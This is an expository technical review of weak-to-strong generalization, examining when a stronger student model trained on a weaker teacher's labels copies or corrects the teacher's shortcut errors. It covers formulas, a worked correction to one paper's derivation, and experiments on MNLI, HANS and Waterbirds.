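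EleutherAI describes the process as a contest between evidence and a prior, the preference the student brings from pretraining. The labels are better evidence for the teacher's rules than for the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth. A small calculation suggests that a few labels could outweigh this prior. Suppose an ideal learner must choose between the overlap rule and the real relation, expects 10% of labels to be wrong, and starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the real relation. Each counterexample that the teacher labels according to the rule multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Seven such labels reverse the learner's preference, because 9 to the power of 7 is about 4.8 million.

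In a short fine-tuning run, a network's weights stay close to their pretrained values, so its prior can last longer than the calculation predicts for an ideal learner. The calculation still explains why the correction would weaken with longer training or more weak labels.

### Simulated errors

Errors that are easy to fit should be easier to copy, and Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial errors. They took the features that a mid-sized GPT-4-family model computes for a set of science questions. The teacher was a simple classifier that used only the first few hundred features, and the student was a classifier that used all of them, so the student could reproduce anything the teacher did.

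| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Those of the classifier with fewer features | Little better than its teacher |
| Random, at the same rate | Much more accurate than its labels |
| Those of a classifier with 300 features, plus random errors | About as accurate as the 300-feature classifier |

The last row separates the two kinds of error most clearly. The student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

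Burns and colleagues then returned to fine-tuning language models and built several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak teacher. The wrong labels fell on random inputs in one set, and in others on the longest inputs, the shortest inputs, or the inputs on which the gold-trained strong model was least sure or most confidently correct. The share recovered varied widely between the sets. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the longest inputs had the wrong labels, students learned to reproduce the errors much faster than with a real weak teacher.

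That last set is the closest of these to a shortcut, because a surface property of the input determines where the label is wrong. The result is also a little surprising, since hardly any of the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested relied on sentence length. But their models could use a linguistic feature instead, whereas in this experiment only length accounted for the errors.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the weak label trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every input that stated the label as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought. The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

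The student's size therefore doesn't protect it from errors that are easy to fit. If a teacher follows the overlap rule, like the one that labelled 10,000 pairs in the earlier example, its errors should be easy for a language model to fit, because the model can readily detect repeated words. However, the simulated errors were as common as a real weak teacher's, while counterexamples make up under 0.2% of MNLI. Training gives the student little incentive to learn a rule that improves the fit on so few inputs. Liu and colleagues analyse how the outcome depends on the share of counterexamples.

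A student that copies its teacher's errors may still keep the real relation in its features. On a subset of the text tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained with gold labels on the base model's frozen features averaged 72%, while full fine-tuning on gold labels averaged 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then fitted the linear classifier with gold labels, it averaged 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answer easier to recover from the features. Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in image models trained on misleading backgrounds.

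### Easy features from the teacher, hard ones from pretraining

The corrective view requires a theory in which training changes the student's features without destroying what the student learned in pretraining. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) provides a simple version, describing three ways in which a student can outperform its teacher, two of them in linear models.

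In one case where the student outperforms its teacher, the teacher has fitted too much of the noise in its data, and the student's own penalty on large weights removes some of it. If the teacher's penalty was already at or above its best value, a student of the same kind cannot do better than the teacher. In another case, the student has learned from pretraining roughly which direction in the data the correct answer depends on. If that direction is accurate enough, the student can beat even a teacher whose penalty is ideal.

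The third mechanism is the one most relevant to shortcuts. The correct answer is the sum of an easy part and a hard part:

y = g(x · a) + h(x · b)

Here x is the input, a and b are two unrelated directions, and g and h are fixed functions. A part is easy if its direction shows up in a simple average. For example, let g(z) = z and h(z) = z² − 1, where z is a standard normal variable. The product of g(z) and z is z², which averages 1, so a model can find direction a by correlating answers with inputs. The product of h(z) and z averages 0 because positive and negative values of z cancel out, so that correlation does not reveal direction b.

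Moniri and Hassani start the teacher, a small neural network, from random weights and give it one training step on labelled data. They prove that its weights pick up direction a and none of direction b. The student starts with b already in its weights, to represent pretraining on other tasks that needed the same skill. After one step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights contain both directions. They compare this to learning to hold a conversation in a new language, where vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the language, while logical reasoning is hard but carries over from other tasks.

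Moniri and Hassani also note that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student lose direction b. That fits the decline in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw late in training. It also helps reconcile Moniri and Hassani's result with the analysis by Wu and colleagues, in which the student ends up with its teacher's blind spots. Moniri and Hassani's student begins with the feature its teacher lacks and stops training early enough to keep it.

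This mechanism only partly explains how a student could correct a shortcut. In this model the easy feature is part of the correct answer, so the student improves by learning it from the teacher. A shortcut is also an easy feature, and the student would learn it in the same way while keeping the hard one. The theorem establishes which directions the student's weights contain, but not how much its answers depend on each, so it doesn't determine how the student answers a counterexample, where the two directions disagree.

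### When teacher and student make the same mistakes

If the student's advantage comes from knowledge that its teacher lacks, the student should gain most when the two models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

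similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of two-way questions. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than this, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers.

Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, for 12 pairs, on 15 of the text tasks from the original study. They measured the similarity of each pair before training the student on weak labels with the confidence loss. Students improved more on tasks where they had been less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for those differences, the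 correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant, but similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation.

The average accuracies, in percent, show how much the students corrected:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Teacher | 79.2 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5 |
| Strong model trained on gold labels | 86.3 |

By the measure of Burns and colleagues, these students recovered about 46% of the performance gap between the teacher and the strong model trained on gold labels. Where the teacher was wrong and the gold-trained model was right, the students were right 71.9% of the time, so they repeated about 28% of the errors they had the ability to avoid. Where the teacher was right and the gold-trained model was wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time, so they also learned things from the teacher that the strong model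 would otherwise have missed.

These figures are averages over whole test sets, so the repeated 28% could be scattered or could be exactly the cases where some rule fails. The difference matters most if the student shares its teacher's shortcut before training begins. The wrong weak labels then reinforce an answer the student already favors, and the confidence loss pushes it further towards that answer.

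A similarity score might not reveal that a teacher and student share a shortcut. Suppose each is 90% accurate, both get every counterexample to the shortcut wrong, and their other errors are independent. If counterexamples make up 5% of the data, the similarity is about 0.47. If they make up 0.2%, roughly as in MNLI, it is about 0.02, so the models' errors look independent even though both models fail on every counterexample.

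*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect shared errors to survive. It proves that a student's expected error is at most its teacher's error, minus the disagreement between the two models, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero when the student's prediction equals the average prediction of the teachers that could have produced that student.

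Suppose the correct value is 1, and half of the possible teachers predict 0.9 and half predict 0.3. Their average squared error is (0.01 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.25. A student that predicts their average, 0.6, has an error of 0.16. Now suppose the input is a counterexample and every possible teacher predicts 0.05. The student also predicts 0.05 and has the same error as the teachers, about 0.90, because averaging removes only the part of the error that varies between teachers. A student can still do better if its pretraining moves it away from the teachers' average, but the remainder is then no longer zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain.

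Shared mistakes may also become more common as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions, measuring each model's similarity only to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Question difficulty does not seem to be the main reason, because similarity was only slightly higher on the harder questions. Goel and colleagues did not sort the shared mistakes by cause, so it's unclear how many come from shortcuts.

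## What decides the outcome: the share of counterexamples on each side

The share of counterexamples can differ between the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data. The labelled share affects how biased the teacher is, and the unlabelled share affects how many of the teacher's biased labels the student trains on. Liu and colleagues varied both shares in a study presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, which makes it the most direct published test of how a shortcut passes from a weak model to a strong one.

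In most of the results, the student improves most on its teacher when the two shares of counterexamples are about equal. When the teacher is biased, making the unlabelled data more balanced usually hurts the student. But the experiments use only image models with frozen backbones, and the theory appears to contain a mistake that exaggerates the harm from unequal shares.

### A simplified shortcut

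The theory replaces classification with regression, in which a model predicts a number. Each input has core features, which determine the correct answer, and group features, which show whether the input belongs to the majority or the minority group. In the cow and camel example, the core features describe the animal, and the group features describe whether the background is typical for that animal.

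The background is then the product of the core and group features, because a typical background is pasture for a cow and desert for a camel. Both models can use the core features and their products with the group features. The correct answer depends only on the core features, so a model that puts any weight on the products is relying on the background.

Liu and colleagues assume that teacher and student have the same core features but different group features. They reason that a strong model has learned from pretraining where cows and camels live, so it needs only a few numbers to represent whether an animal is in its usual setting. A weaker model without that knowledge needs a less direct method that takes more numbers. Either model could solve the task perfectly with enough labelled data, but the teacher falls short because the labels it trains on are few and noisy, and it has more weights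 to estimate.

The teacher fits the labelled data by least squares, choosing the weights that give the smallest squared error. It then labels the unlabelled inputs, and the student fits those labels the same way.

### The errors of teacher and student

The error here is the average squared difference between a model's prediction and the correct answer on test data. The formulas use these symbols:

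| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| η_ℓ | Share of counterexamples in the teacher's labelled data |
| η_u | Share of counterexamples in the unlabelled data |
| η_t | Share of counterexamples in the test data (0.5 if balanced, 1 if it has nothing else) |
| p_T | Number of group features in the teacher, plus one |
| μ_T, μ_S | Difference between the two groups' average group features, in the teacher and in the student |
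| σ² | Variance of a group feature within one group |
| M | Group separation, equal to ‖μ_T‖² / σ² |
| Ξ | Similarity, a table of overlaps between the teacher's and the student's group features (all zeros if they have nothing in common) |

As the number of core features and the amounts of data grow in proportion, the errors approach these limits:

teacher's error = c · [p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² · M]

student's error = c · [1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ) · μ_T + (η_t − η_u) · Ξμ_S‖² / σ² + r]

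The unit c is the variance of the label noise times the number of core features, divided by the number of labelled examples. The remainder r shrinks to zero as the amount of unlabelled data grows.

The teacher's error has two parts. It pays p_T for estimating its weights from noisy labels, and it pays a penalty when the test data has a different share of counterexamples from its training data. The student's error simplifies if its group features have nothing in common with the teacher's:

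student's error = c · [1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² · M + r]

Suppose the teacher has one group feature, so p_T is 2, and the separation M is 20. The labelled share is 0.4 and the test data is balanced. In units of c, the teacher's error is 2 + (0.5 − 0.4)² × 20 = 2.2. With plenty of unlabelled data, the student's error depends on the unlabelled share:

- At 0.4, the same as the labelled share, it is 1 + 0 = 1.0, less than half the teacher's.
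- At 0.1, it is 1 + (0.1 − 0.4)² × 20 = 2.8, so the student does worse than its teacher.

By this formula, the student does worse whenever the share of counterexamples in the unlabelled data is below about 0.155. More unlabelled data doesn't help, because the penalty for unequal shares doesn't depend on the number of unlabelled examples. More labelled data reduces c and therefore the errors of both models, but doesn't change the ratio between the errors.

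The remainder r is small in comparison. It adds 0.08 to the student's error if the student also has one group feature, which barely separates the groups, and there are 25 unlabelled examples per core feature.

### Similar and dissimilar students

A student with exactly the same group features as its teacher reproduces the teacher's predictions. In the example, its error is 2.2 whatever the share of counterexamples in the unlabelled data. A student improves on its teacher only to the extent that it encodes the groups differently.

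With zero similarity and plenty of unlabelled data, the number of group features in the student drops out of the formula. The gain then comes from the difference between the two models, not from the student's more compact encoding, which is why it was called strong. Goel and colleagues also found larger gains for less similar pairs of language models, though they measured similarity between the models' answers rather than their features.

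Simulations with 2,048 core features matched the formulas. The gain fell as the models became more similar, and with dissimilar models it was largest when the two shares were about equal. But with a labelled share of 0.1, the best unlabelled share rose from 0.10 to 0.34 when Liu and colleagues made the student's group features separate the groups more strongly.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove more generally that a student that learns a linear function of fixed features inherits the parts of its teacher's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the largest error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

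They also show that unlabelled data cannot reveal whether the student will beat its teacher. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and suppose the student can use u and z but not v. The teacher's label is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The outcome depends on the correct answer:

| Correct answer | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
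| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The inputs, the teacher's labels and the student are the same in both rows. In the first row, the student loses something useful by dropping v, while in the second, dropping v removes part of an error. Telling which row applies requires at least some gold labels, not just the teacher's.

### A mistake in the derivation

The formulas for shares of counterexamples give inconsistent results. The error on a test set that is half majority and half minority should be the average of the errors on the two groups. In the worked example, the formula gives the teacher an error of 5.2 on the majority group (η_t = 0) and 9.2 on the minority group (η_t = 1), which average 7.2, but it gives 2.2 for the balanced test set.

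The cause seems to be one term in the derivation, which needs the average square of a group feature. Liu and colleagues define the minority as a share η of inputs whose group feature averages μ, while for the rest it averages 0. These averages should contribute η · μ² to the average square, but the derivation uses η² · μ². That would be right if the inputs formed a single cluster whose centre moved with η. With two separate groups, it leaves out most of the variation between them. At η = 0.4 and μ² = 20, the contribution should be 8, not 3.2.

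The next table shows the same calculation with two groups, again for p_T = 2, M = 20, balanced test data and plenty of unlabelled data. The calculation assumes that the student's group features have nothing in common with the teacher's and carry no information about the group.

| Labelled share | Unlabelled share | Teacher, published formula | Student, published formula | Teacher, two groups | Student, two groups |
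|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.80 | 2.07 | 1.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 2.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.05 | 1.00 | 6.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.05 | 5.05 | 6.15 | 3.08 |

The failure in the first row disappears. Under these assumptions, the student's error becomes

c · [1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² · M / (1 + η_ℓ(1 − η_ℓ) · M)]

and on balanced test data it is below the teacher's for any two shares between 0 and 0.5. The simulations matched the published formulas, so they probably drew the group features in the same simplified way.

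After the correction, the student's error is still lowest when the shares are equal and still grows with the square of the difference. For the heavily biased teacher in the last two rows, balancing the unlabelled data triples the student's error. The corrected theory therefore supports the claim that unequal shares reduce the gain, but not that they make the student worse than its teacher on balanced test data, at least in this simple case.

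### Five image models and four datasets

Liu and colleagues used five pretrained image backbones: ResNet-18, a CLIP ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-L, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and MAE ViT-B/16 (pretrained to fill in hidden patches). They froze all five and trained only the final classifiers. The five backbones form ten pairs.

The four datasets are Waterbirds, ImageNet-9, BFFHQ (a set of face photographs) and BG-COCO, which the researchers made by placing cats and dogs in front of new scenes.

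| Dataset | What goes together in most pictures | Original training pictures | Share of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds and water, landbirds and land | 4,795 | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young and female, old and male | 19,200 | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cats and indoor scenes, dogs and parks | 4,000 | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Objects and backgrounds from the same class | 4,050 | 0% |

The test sets were balanced, so average accuracy gives each group equal weight. For ImageNet-9, Liu and colleagues treated the set of pictures with random backgrounds as having 50% counterexamples, because a random background carries no information about the class.

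They trained each teacher either on balanced data or on data with the original share of counterexamples. For each kind of teacher, they then varied the share of counterexamples in the unlabelled data and recorded the student's gain in accuracy over the teacher. The table shows how many of the ten pairs changed in the direction the theory predicts as that share increased.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher, gain rose (average / worst group) | Biased teacher, gain fell (average / worst group) |
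|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 / 10 | 7 / 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 / 9 | 8 / 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 / 10 | 8 / 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 / none defined | 9 / none defined |

With a balanced teacher, the result held in 36 of 40 cases for average accuracy and 29 of 30 for the worst group. A student trained on unlabelled data with few counterexamples gains less even when its teacher has seen balanced data, so the student learns part of the shortcut from the images. Lee and Lee reached a similar conclusion in ordinary distillation, where the students were smaller than their teachers.

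With a biased teacher, the result held in 32 of 40 cases for average accuracy and 22 of 30 for worst-group accuracy. These counts overstate how much independent evidence there is, because the ten model pairs share five models.

When the unlabelled data had the same small share of counterexamples as the biased teacher's training data, the average gain was positive on all four datasets, so on this measure a student can do better than a biased teacher without extra counterexamples. Averaged over teacher-student pairs, the gains and losses were mostly within a few percentage points for average accuracy and about 10 points for worst-group accuracy.

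### Why balancing the unlabelled data can hurt

The gain under a biased teacher very likely fell because the student got worse, not because the teacher got better. In the appendix, Liu and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples among the unlabelled pictures but kept the number of those pictures, the labelled data and the test data fixed, so the teacher's accuracy stayed the same. This is an inference from the set-up, because they report gains and not the student's accuracy at each share.

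The result is surprising because balancing usually helps when the labels are correct. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, greatly improved worst-group accuracy by deleting majority examples until the groups were equal. Each correctly labeled counterexample is evidence against the shortcut, but counterexamples are the pictures a biased teacher is most likely to mislabel. If a teacher correctly labels 95% of majority pictures and 60% of counterexamples, raising the share of counterexamples from 5% to 50% lowers its overall accuracy from about 93% to 77.5%.

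The theory also gives a subtler reason. A line fitted to noisy points is most reliable near their centre, and the teacher's predictions are likewise most reliable for the mix of groups in its labelled data. A student that doesn't share the teacher's group features cannot copy how the teacher's predictions change with the group, so it learns the teacher's average behaviour over the unlabelled data. That average is most reliable when the unlabelled data has the same mix as the labelled data. If half of the unlabelled data consists of counterexamples, the average shifts towards inputs on which the teacher had little training.

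In the error table for the two-group calculation, the teacher with a labelled share of 0.05 has an error of 1.54 on ordinary inputs (the majority group) and 10.77 on counterexamples (the minority group). A student trained on balanced unlabelled data has an error of 3.08 on both, which is much lower than its teacher's on counterexamples but twice as high on ordinary inputs. A student trained on data with 5% counterexamples has an error of 1.0 on both.

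Liu and colleagues also discuss this as a question of fairness between groups. When the models are dissimilar and the unlabelled data is balanced, the student's error is the same for both groups however biased the teacher is, but the bias still raises the overall error. Equal accuracy across groups is therefore not enough to show that the teacher is unbiased.

The results suggest that people collecting unlabelled data should match its share of counterexamples to that of the labelled data instead of balancing it. This requires knowing roughly how common counterexamples are in both sets, which is possible for Waterbirds but harder for a shortcut that nobody has identified. The advice also assumes a fixed teacher. Balanced labelled data would help more if it were available, since in the theory a balanced teacher and balanced unlabelled data give low error for both models. Where neither set can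 change, Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about.

### Teachers that the theory leaves out

In the theory, the teacher has every core feature it needs, and all its errors come from noise in a limited number of labels. If the labelled data grew without limit, the teacher's error would fall to zero, even if counterexamples made up a very small share of the data.

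The smallest BERT models don't behave this way. After training on MNLI's 393,000 pairs, BERT-tiny still mislabelled 99.6% of the HANS counterexamples. Too little useful data could explain this error rate, since only 727 of the training pairs are full counterexamples, and the model might improve with more. But the theory doesn't predict the direction of the errors. Errors caused by label noise vary between labelled samples and average out to zero, so a teacher would be as likely to overweight the background in one direction as in the other. BERT-tiny erred almost entirely towards the overlap rule.

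In the theory, then, a "biased" teacher is one that makes larger errors on counterexamples, not one that consistently follows a shortcut. The difference affects the student because errors that follow a rule don't cancel out the way scattered errors do.

If the teacher lacks a core feature, more data cannot reduce its error below a certain level, and in the analysis by Wu and colleagues the student inherits the same gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) lists both missing features and wrong labels as reasons for poor weak-to-strong training, and notes that a shift in the data often makes both worse. When the two datasets have unequal shares of counterexamples, a feature missing from the teacher would therefore add to the penalty from the difference between them.

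The assumption that the teacher can represent the task is more plausible for pretrained image models. The biased ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues refitted on Waterbirds, for example, already had most of the features it needed. The experiments with five frozen backbones also use pretrained image models, which may be why their results agree with the theory.

It is less certain that the strong student separates the core features from the background better than the teacher does. Larger image models usually rely less on backgrounds, but larger CLIP models did no better on average when a picture contained two misleading cues. The formula also accounts only for the number of group features the student has and their overlap with the teacher's. If pretraining on similar web data gives both models the same group features, the overlap is high and the student mostly copies its teacher.

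The theory describes training in which the features hardly change, which is a further problem for applying it to full fine-tuning. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes that many earlier analyses share this limit and also assume particular differences between the weak and strong models' feature spaces. Li and Cai's results also exclude nonlinear fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues leave training beyond this regime to future work. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models, accuracy often rose and then fell during training, a pattern that a formula for the final solution of a least-squares fit cannot reproduce.

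More unlabelled data may not always help, either. According to the formulas, a student with the same share of counterexamples as its teacher always beats the teacher once it has enough labels. But *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that the gain can be largest with an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples, in a linear setting where both models use the same features. It also cites work by Busbridge and colleagues on distillation in language models, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the gain even when the student was much larger than the teacher. With that many labels, a student may fit the teacher's errors and lose any advantage from pretraining.

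### What a test with language models would look like

No direct test of shortcut transfer between language models on HANS or PAWS appears to have been published. Burns and colleagues' study includes a PAWS task, but its teachers were trained on PAWS itself, so it does not test this transfer. The closest evidence for language models comes from tests of a single model trained on gold labels.

The earlier calculation with 10,000 sentence pairs extends to other teachers and other shares of counterexamples. If a teacher mislabels a fraction e of the counterexamples, and counterexamples make up a share η_u of the unlabelled data, then the overlap rule's agreement with the weak labels is higher than the real relation's by η_u × (2e − 1). The table gives this difference in percentage points, and a negative number means the real relation fits better.

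| Teacher | Error on counterexamples | Unlabelled share 0.2% | Unlabelled share 5% | Unlabelled share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 99.6% | +0.2 | +5.0 | +49.6 |
| BERT-base | 73.3% | +0.1 | +2.3 | +23.3 |
| A teacher trained on many counterexamples | 10% (assumed) | −0.2 | −4.0 | −40.0 |

The labelled data determines how often the teacher gets counterexamples wrong, and therefore the sign of their effect on the student. The share of counterexamples in the unlabelled data determines the size of that effect. This matches the image experiments when the teacher is wrong on more than half of the counterexamples. For a teacher that is wrong on 40% of them, it predicts that extra counterexamples push the student towards the real relation, while the theory of Liu, Dong and Lei predicts that they lower the student's gain. Testing teachers with error rates above and below 50% on counterexamples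 would show which account holds for language models.

At MNLI's counterexample share of about 0.2%, the advantage is so small in every row that the student's pretraining may decide the outcome. But a few counterexamples can still matter. When Tu and colleagues deleted 228 pairs from 364,000 Quora questions, BERT-base lost most of its PAWS gains from extra training tasks. A teacher that follows the overlap rule would keep such pairs but label them wrongly, which should harm a student at least as much as deleting them.

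A full test would train teachers on MNLI with either its existing counterexamples or many more. Each teacher would then label several versions of a second set of pairs, all the same size, with between 0.2% and 50% counterexamples. The student would need to be a model that does fairly well on HANS after training on gold labels, such as RoBERTa-large. A copy of the student trained on gold labels for the same pairs would show how much of any loss comes from the teacher. The extra counterexamples must come from a different source than the HANS templates, or the student could learn the templates instead of the relation. Each run would also need several seeds, because copies of BERT-base differ widely on HANS.

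## Can shortcut errors be found and repaired?

Undoing the harm from biased weak labels depends on identifying which labels are wrong. The mistakes worth finding are those that follow a shortcut, because they don't average out in training as random mistakes mostly do. The available signals are the teacher's confidence, the student's confidence and gold labels. Neither kind of confidence requires extra annotation, but both can miss shortcut errors.

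### Dropping the labels the teacher is unsure of

A common filter keeps only the weak labels to which the teacher gives a high probability. This works badly against a shortcut because the teacher is often confident whenever the cue is present. Sanh and colleagues sorted by hand 1,000 wrong answers that the small model had given with high confidence, and most fitted a known cue.

In the earlier example of 10,000 sentence pairs, the teacher mislabels 498 of the 500 counterexamples and 259 other pairs. Suppose a filter drops the 2,000 least confident labels, all on low-overlap pairs, and 200 of them are wrong. Label accuracy rises from 92.4% to 93.0%, but all 498 wrong labels on counterexamples remain, and they now make up 89% of the errors instead of 66%. The overlap rule's advantage over the real relation in matching the labels grows from 5.0 to 6.2 percentage points.

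Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured how such a filter affects each group. They trained ordinary models on five datasets and let each model answer only when its confidence passed a threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five as the threshold went up, but accuracy on the worst group did not follow:

- On CelebA it fell, so the more confident the model was about a picture from that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
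- On Waterbirds, a chest X-ray dataset and CivilComments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On MNLI, where the cue was negation words, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only the half of the pairs it was surest about. The second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

The filter therefore removed most of the second-worst group's errors on MNLI but less than a third of the worst group's. Jones and colleagues got similar results when they measured confidence another way, by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off.

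They explain the pattern with the margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative when the model is wrong. If a group's margins follow a symmetric distribution that meets a condition on its shape, as normal distributions do, raising the threshold improves the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. For example, if the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5, accuracy is 69% without a threshold and 82% with a threshold of 1. With a mean of −0.5, it falls from 31% to 18%.

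BERT-tiny and BERT-base both get well under half of the HANS counterexamples right. If their margins are roughly symmetric, a confidence filter would raise the share of wrong labels among the counterexamples it keeps. This is an extrapolation, because Jones and colleagues studied standard models on test data and did not train a student on the filtered labels. They also tested models trained with group DRO, which have similar accuracy on every group, and for those the filter improved worst-group accuracy on all five datasets. So the filter works best with a teacher that already relies little on the shortcut.

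Theories of weak-to-strong training give a reason to drop doubtful labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a student can learn to label the kinds of examples on which its teacher had low confidence, even when training leaves those examples out. In this account, the student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. A student that adopts the overlap rule can fit those mistakes with very few additional errors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) adds that filtering helps only if the kept and dropped examples have similar distributions. A shortcut breaks this assumption when the filter keeps nearly all the pairs with the cue and drops many without it.

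### Learning when to trust the teacher

A filter can also use gold labels from a related dataset. *Trust Functions* trains a small neural network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer is correct. It trains the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then uses it to choose weak labels on five other sets. The table gives the student's average accuracy, in percent, across the five sets, with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 as teacher.

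| Student's training labels | 4-billion student | 14-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 79.4 |
| Weak labels, chosen at random | 78.5 | 86.0 |
| Weak labels the teacher was most confident about | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| Weak labels the trained network trusted most | 80.0 | 87.1 |
| Gold labels | 80.6 | 87.0 |

Choosing examples by the teacher's confidence was hardly better than choosing at random, while choosing them with the trained network came close to gold labels. None of these experiments had a planted shortcut or reported results by group. On chess puzzles, the network tended to choose easier examples, and counterexamples are usually hard for a weak teacher. The researchers warn that their method could amplify biases in the teacher's internal representations.

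The trained network learns to recognise correct answers from labelled data, so that data needs to include counterexamples to the shortcut. If they are as rare as in MNLI, a teacher that follows the overlap rule is right nearly every time it answers "entailment" on a high-overlap example. A network trained on such data would be unlikely to learn to treat those answers as unreliable.

The paper also describes how to choose the cutoff. A small labelled sample from the new data gives an upper estimate of the share of wrong labels at each trust score, and the user picks the lowest cutoff that keeps this share under a target, such as 10%. The target applies to the kept labels as a whole, so if 5% of the kept examples are counterexamples, all of those could be mislabelled and the set could still meet the target.

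### Retraining on the examples the student is sure of

Liu and colleagues use the student's confidence instead. Their method, Enhanced-W2S, was designed for cases where the labelled and unlabelled data have very different shares of counterexamples. It has three steps:

1. Train the student on the teacher's labels as usual.
2. Rank the unlabelled examples by the entropy of the student's predictions, which is low when the student puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Keep a fixed share with the lowest entropy.
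3. Retrain the student on the teacher's labels for those examples, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

The loss for one example is

L = (1 − P^q) / q

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label, and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Compared with cross-entropy, it multiplies each label's effect on the student by P^q. If q is 0.7 and the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 0.01, the label has only 4% of its usual effect. At a probability of 0.9 it keeps 93%. The student can therefore disregard a label that it strongly disagrees with, though this also protects the student's own confident mistakes.

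The experiments covered two settings on the same four image datasets as before. In one, the teacher trained on balanced data and the unlabelled images had few counterexamples to the shortcut. In the other, the teacher's training data had few counterexamples and the unlabelled images were balanced. The method improved average accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, setting and model pair. All three failures were in the second setting, with model pairs that included the MAE backbone.

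Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by an average of 21.14% in relative terms, so a student at 50% would reach about 61%. The table lists the relative gains by setting, in percent.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher: average | Balanced teacher: worst group | Biased teacher: average | Biased teacher: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 32.2 |
| BFFHQ | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
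| BG-COCO | 10.5 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2 | none defined | 11.2 | none defined |

The Waterbirds figure comes mostly from the setting with a biased teacher, where the relative gain was 32%. In that setting, the worst group gained less than 4% on the other two datasets with groups.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, which rewards the student for keeping its current answer. On Waterbirds with a biased teacher, the new method's relative gain in worst-group accuracy was 3.4 percentage points larger, so the confidence loss alone must have achieved a gain of nearly 29%. Most of the benefit for the worst group seems to come from giving more weight to the student's own answers, which both methods do.

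### What the selection throws away

Liu and colleagues found that when the teacher was biased and the unlabelled data were balanced, the student's most confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and both models nearly always labelled them correctly. Selecting by confidence therefore discards most of the counterexamples, including those the teacher labelled correctly, even though counterexamples make up half of the unlabelled pictures.

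Selecting confident pictures still mattered more than the new loss. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the unlabelled pictures lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while replacing the new loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4 points. With a balanced teacher, the drops were 3.6 and 5.2 points respectively, so the loss mattered more. A balanced teacher's labels on counterexamples are more reliable, so there is less to gain from dropping them.

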